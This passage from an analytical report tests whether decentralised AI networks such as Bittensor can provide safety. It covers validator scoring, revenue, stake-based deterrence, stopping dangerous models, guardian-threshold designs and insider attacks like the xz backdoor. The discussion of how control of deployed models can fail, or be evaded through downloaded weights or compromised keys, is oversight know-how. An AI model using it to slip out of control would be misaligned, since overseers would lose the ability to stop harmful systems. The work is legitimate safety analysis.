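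On these figures, Bittensor seems to reward wealth more than quality, but miners may have large stakes because they are paid well. The rules do not base a miner's pay on its own stake, and successful miners can stake the tokens they earn. The measure of performance is also weak, because it records how far validators agreed about a miner, so a miner that fooled them all would score well. Lui and Sun tried basing miners' pay more heavily on this measure. The strongest version raised the correlation between pay and performance by 0.36, but it would also pay miners more for winning validators' agreement, whether or not they deserved it.

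Clearer evidence shows that participants adapt to whatever formula pays them. Until June 2026, Bittensor gave more TAO to subnets that attracted more staked TAO than they lost. Miners tend to sell what they earn, which counted as a loss, so a subnet could gain by paying its miners less. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were withholding at least 99 percent of their miners' pay. Bittensor now penalises such withholding, but TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* predicts that teams will look for ways round the new rules too.

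No safety subnet appears to have published a trial in which an outsider controlled the hidden answers. Trishool's contest to spot a misaligned model has a known answer, but Trishool's operator knows it too.

### Test 2: Do outside customers pay for safety?

Emissions have value only while people want to hold the token. If its price collapses, a safety subnet that depends on emissions loses its testers, perhaps just when customers need them. Paying customers also encourage work that somebody finds useful.

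A safety subnet would pass if, for a full year, outside buyers paid enough to cover everything its miners, validators and owner received. Buyers funded by emissions should not count. A government or charity that pays for published research should count, because customers rarely pay for work that benefits everyone, and a funder can stop paying if the work is poor.

Estimates of the whole network's revenue vary widely because they count different things. Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) includes only customer revenue that Pine considered verifiable. Gaspar counts transaction fees and subnet registration fees, which aren't sales of AI services. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR* adds up the reported sales of three subnets that rent out computing or run models. The highest claim is in *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in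 Real AI Revenue* (2026) by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells services to blockchain developers. For comparison, *Bittensor and TAO*, an analysis of the token's economics, values a year's emissions at about $323 million. Pine values them at about $360 million because it used a higher token price.

| Amount counted | Yearly rate | Share of $360 million in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable customer revenue (Pine Analytics) | $3–15 million | 1–4% |
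| Registration and transaction fees (Gaspar) | $17 million | 5% |
| Sales of three computing subnets (TAO Daily) | $20 million | 6% |
| Claimed sales of all subnets (BlockEden.xyz) | $172 million | 48% |

The $172 million is a claimed $43 million for the first quarter of 2026, multiplied by four. BlockEden.xyz gives a revenue figure for only one subnet, Targon, which it projects will earn about $10.4 million a year, or $2.6 million a quarter. Adding Pine's highest estimate for Chutes brings the quarterly total to $3.2 million and leaves nearly $40 million unexplained. The lower figures are therefore more believable, though they may miss private contracts because Bittensor's public ledger records token transfers rather than sales to customers.

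Pine Analytics calculates that Chutes received $22 to $40 in emissions for every dollar its customers paid, and that without emissions it would have to charge about $1.41 to process a million tokens of text, compared with about 88 cents at a conventional competitor. TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* objects that critics wrongly assume emissions go straight to participants. This is a fair criticism of the $1.41 figure, which counts all of Chutes' emissions as a cost of running the service. New TAO mostly supports the market for the subnet's token, though token holders still bear the cost.

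Supporters also compare emissions to the money that investors put into young companies. But investors subsidise a much smaller share of costs, at least at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026.

Use of such networks is growing. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that token volume at seven providers that use cryptocurrency rose 7.5-fold between January and October. But weekly volume on OpenRouter rose twentyfold between the start of the year and early September, so these providers probably lost market share. None of these figures separates payments for safety from payments for cheap computing.

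Open-source software shows what can happen when many people depend on a public good and few pay for it. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a two-year-old flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. Attackers could use it to read passwords and encryption keys from roughly half a million websites. The foundation behind OpenSSL had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one person worked on the software full time. Openness did help in the end, because researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and anybody could check the repair. Technology companies then pledged several million dollars to support this kind of software. A network could use emissions to pay for such work before a disaster, but this would not happen automatically.

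### Test 3: Does someone bear the loss?

A network can hold participants responsible by making them put up a stake. Suppose that a validator gains G by approving a model without testing it. With probability p, the network catches the validator, takes back the gain and confiscates a stake of S. Otherwise the validator keeps G. The expected profit from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pS,

which is zero or less when

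S ≥ G × (1 − p)/p.

If the gain is $100,000 and the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the stake must be at least $100,000 × 0.95/0.05, or $1.9 million.

| Chance of being caught | Stake that deters a gain of $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 |
| 20% | $400,000 |
| 5% | $1.9 million |
| 1% | $9.9 million |

A validator that has already hidden or spent the gain can lose only the stake, so the required stake becomes G/p, or $2 million in the 5 percent case. The stake also has to keep its value until the network confiscates it. If news of the scandal cuts the token's price by 40 percent, a stake must be worth about $3.2 million beforehand to be worth $1.9 million afterwards. Honest validators who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere would each need to earn an extra $190,000 a year to make up for locking up $1.9 million, and most people could not afford to take part.

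A stake large enough to deter cheating may not compensate the victims, because its size depends on the cheat's gain rather than the harm. If the untested model causes $10 million of damage, the $1.9 million stake would cover 19 percent of it, and only in the one case in twenty when the network catches the cheat. If the protocol destroys confiscated tokens, the victims receive nothing. Confiscation also does not help people harmed by a validator that tested the model properly but made an honest mistake.

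A network would pass this test if a named insurer or fund promised to pay at least 90 percent of proven losses within six months, up to a published limit large enough to cover a serious accident. The money should be in ordinary currency, because the network's own token is likely to lose value when victims make claims. Bittensor fails this test because its Yuma Consensus mechanism neither confiscates a dishonest validator's stake nor compensates outsiders.

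Decentralised finance, in which programs on a public ledger do the work of banks and exchanges, has tested open networks with large sums at risk. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $3.1 billion in thefts from such projects in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023. Audits have not reliably prevented these thefts. Six firms had audited the lending project Euler before an attacker took $197 million from it in March 2023. One of them, Sherlock, had reviewed the faulty code and also sold cover against such losses. It approved a $4.5 million payment, about 2 percent of the loss, and users recovered their money mainly because the attacker returned it. Balancer, whose code had also passed several audits, lost more than $100 million in November 2025.

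Central control does not prevent theft either. Bybit, an exchange run by a company, had about $1.5 billion stolen in February 2025, but it covered its customers' losses. Courts may sometimes hold somebody liable for a project without an owner. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the basis that Lido, a service run by its token holders, was a partnership and that some large investors could be liable as partners. The threat of liability could make investors more careful, but only those whom victims can identify.

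### Test 4: Can someone stop a dangerous model?

A safety test is of little use if nobody can act on a bad result. In June 2026, *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026) reported that a single export control order had taken two of the world's most capable AI models offline everywhere in one evening. Jones presents this as an argument for decentralised AI, since customers lost a service they relied on. But it also shows how quickly a few companies can withdraw a model, which the public would want if the model were dangerous.

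In July 2024 an attacker began draining Bittensor users' wallets and took about $8 million. The foundation that develops the network noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes and halted all transactions 15 minutes later, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. Halting transactions would also stop payments to anyone running a dangerous model, but the model would keep working on their computers.

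Voluntary cooperation is unlikely to be enough to remove a harmful model from a decentralised network. If 1,000 independent suppliers host the model and each has a 99 percent chance of complying with a request to remove it, about ten will probably keep it running. The chance that all of them comply is about 0.004 percent. When safety depends on the weakest participant, one remaining copy may be enough to cause harm.

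Released models are harder still to withdraw. In March 2026 a Bittensor subnet called Templar finished training Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. More than 70 contributors supplied the computing power over ordinary internet connections, according to BlockEden.xyz. The model scored about as well on a common knowledge test as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, so it was far from the most capable. But anybody can download it, and no network can recall a downloaded copy. The same is true of Llama 2, even though a company released it. Developers can reliably prevent copies of a capable model from spreading beyond recall only before they release it.

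A network could show that it can respond to a dangerous model by holding unannounced drills with a harmless stand-in. To pass, it should stop 95 percent of the computing capacity serving the model within an hour and end all payments for it within a day. It should also be able to send out a corrected version and restore service quickly after a false alarm. No network appears to have published the results of such a drill.

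### Test 5: Can unsafe work earn elsewhere in the network?

Suppose a safety subnet on Bittensor rejects a model because it helps people commit fraud. Subnet owners set their own rules, so the safety subnet cannot stop another subnet from paying for the same model. If one does, the work moves there instead of stopping.

Bittensor removes subnets mostly because their tokens are unpopular. Gaspar explains that when all 128 places are full and someone wants to add another subnet, the protocol removes the one with the lowest average token price, excluding those in their first four months. A safety subnet with an unpopular token could lose its place to a profitable subnet whose operators ignore safety. Bittensor's newer power to block emissions also targets unproductive subnets rather than dangerous ones.

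Enforcement would also require detecting unsafe work. Mafrur notes that many of these projects run their models outside the public ledger, so the ledger shows who was paid but not what the model did. A miner banned under one name may also be able to register under another.

Three remedies could work together. The network could pay only those subnets that followed a few common rules, such as not serving models that had failed a specified test. It could hold back part of each miner's pay for several months, so that anyone who discarded a banned identity would lose money. It could also require each participant to post a single stake covering their work in every subnet.

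Testers could check whether a network prevents people from earning money for prohibited work by making 300 disguised attempts to do so, spread across all its subnets. If none succeeded, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar attempts would succeed. The testers would have to vary their methods, since repeating one clumsy attempt 300 times would prove very little. Even a network that passed could not stop people from being paid for the same work on a rival network or directly by a criminal.

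### Test 6: Is control really dispersed?

A network offers no more protection than a company if its founder or a large investor can weaken a safeguard without anyone else's agreement. Such control can come from the keys that authorise changes to the software, the stake that decides validators' influence, or the ability to move token prices.

Three people's keys are enough to authorise software upgrades and protocol changes on Bittensor. Bittensor's *Governance* calls these keys, which belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the "Triumvirate". As of mid-2026, token holders had no vote on these decisions. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August, describes a replacement in which other groups would review the Triumvirate's decisions. Bittensor had not yet introduced this system, and the review would add no check until those groups had members. The network's stated goal was fully decentralised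 governance by the end of 2026.

Stake was also highly concentrated. In the median subnet that Lui and Sun examined, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. Among validators, who score the work, the figure was 66 percent. In more than half of subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets could have formed a majority and decided which scores counted. Some large wallets pool tokens from many people, but the validator running the wallet still submits the scores. The data end in February 2025, when Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, so the distribution may have changed since.

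Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts at the 88th percentile, so the largest 12 percent of wallets would count equally. They calculate that a majority would then require about 20 percent of wallets instead of 1 or 2 percent. But the protection assumes that each wallet has a different owner. Somebody with 50 times the permitted stake could divide it among 50 wallets, unless the network made extra wallets expensive or checked people's identities, which many participants chose an anonymous network to avoid.

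A dispute in April 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell who controls a network. Covenant AI, the company that had trained Covenant-72B and ran three of Bittensor's leading subnets, announced that it was leaving. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the Triumvirate and punishing Covenant, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves answered the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

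| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so, but he sold some of their tokens because the subnets were not running, which affected emissions as anyone's sale would |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism and later restored the power |
| He retired Covenant's infrastructure without its consent | He was not sure what this meant |
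| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were small, at less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Gaspar, whose business benefits from interest in Bittensor, thinks many of the allegations have been dispelled. Some may be wrong, but Steeves's own account shows that a rich token holder could reduce a subnet's income just by selling tokens. A safety subnet that criticised such a person would risk losing income even if nobody misused a key.

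Covenant had power over its investors too. It sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, and the prices of its subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40 percent almost immediately. Steeves proposed requiring owners to lock up tokens to keep control of a subnet. This would give investors some warning, although Gaspar points out that owners could still sell their locked tokens privately.

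TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* describes a related plan that would let a challenger take over a subnet more than a year old once committed tokens reached a threshold of 10 percent. This could rescue a subnet whose owner had left, but it could also let somebody buy control of a safety subnet and turn off its safeguards. The safeguards would therefore need protection that did not depend on who owned the subnet.

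Counting key holders isn't enough, because they may not be independent. Ronin, a network built for an online game, needed five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. The game's developer held four and still had permission to use a fifth, so attackers who broke into the company in 2022 were able to take more than $600 million. Nobody noticed for six days, although the ledger was public. Behnke (2024), in *Explained*, describes a 2024 theft on Bittensor that came through a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download software. If nine key holders all install the same malicious program, they offer little more protection than one, even if they are all honest.

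An attacker can be a trusted insider. In 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. Jia Tan had spent more than two years making helpful contributions, and the overworked volunteer who maintained the program had given him authority over it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the attack after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. He could trace the delay because the code was open, and he found the backdoor before most systems had installed the compromised version. However, nobody had assigned him to look for attacks.

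To pass this test, a network should require at least seven independent parties to agree before a safeguard is weakened, and it should publish the proposal a week before the change takes effect. An auditor would have to check who employs, funds and advises each party. The network could then give a tester one insider's keys and permissions and see whether the tester could switch off a safeguard.

### Stopping quickly without a master switch

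A network that passes Test 4 may fail Test 6. Bittensor's foundation was able to halt transactions within 35 minutes because a few people had the power to do so, and they could also have used that power for a bad reason. If thousands of token holders had needed to vote first, no single person could have abused the power, but the thief would have had days to finish stealing.

One way to ease the conflict is to make safeguards easy to apply and hard to remove. Suppose that nine guardians can each be reached within an hour with a probability of 70 percent, and that each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If their availability and honesty are independent, the number who must agree has these effects:

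| Guardians who must agree | Chance that enough respond within an hour | Chance that enough are corrupt to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.0003% |

The network could let any three guardians pause a model for 72 hours and require seven to extend the pause or weaken a safeguard. Three corrupt guardians could then pause a model without good reason but could not weaken its safeguards. They could repeat the pause to harm a competitor, so the network should limit repeated pauses and make guardians publish their reasons. The guardians would also need to work for different organisations and use different software. Bittensor's three keys all belong to one foundation, so the calculation does not apply to them.

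This arrangement gives up some decentralisation, since nine people would have a power that others lack. It also wouldn't work on models that anyone can download. To be able to stop its most dangerous models, a network would have to keep their weights private, or divide them so that no participant has a complete copy and show that participants can't reassemble them.

### A fair comparison with a central developer

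A network could pass all six tests and still be a poor way to buy safety. Researchers would have to check this by giving the network and a conventional team the same work. They might choose 20 AI systems that neither had seen, and give each $2 million and three months to find and repair serious faults.

The comparison should include a third team, a company that pays outsiders prizes in dollars for finding faults. Many of the advantages that advocates claim, such as access to a nurse's knowledge of hospitals, come from inviting outsiders and do not require a token. If the company did as well as the network, the token would have added nothing.

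Researchers should also count costs in full for both sides. They should value emissions at the market price on the day the network pays them, and include what goes to validators and the owner. Under Bittensor's default split, miners would receive only $820,000 of the $2 million. The conventional team's budget should include its managers, offices and computing.

Judges who did not know which team had sent a report would decide whether each fault was real and how much harm it could do. They would also test the repaired systems with hidden attacks and check how often the systems refused harmless requests. If the network's repairs prevented more harm than the conventional team's on 15 or more of the 20 systems, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a network only as good as the conventional team would do that well about 2 percent of the time.

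The researchers should also apply the six tests to the central developer. A company could fail the test on dispersed control, since its executives can usually overrule its safety staff, and the test on paying for harm, if a disaster cost more than the company owned.
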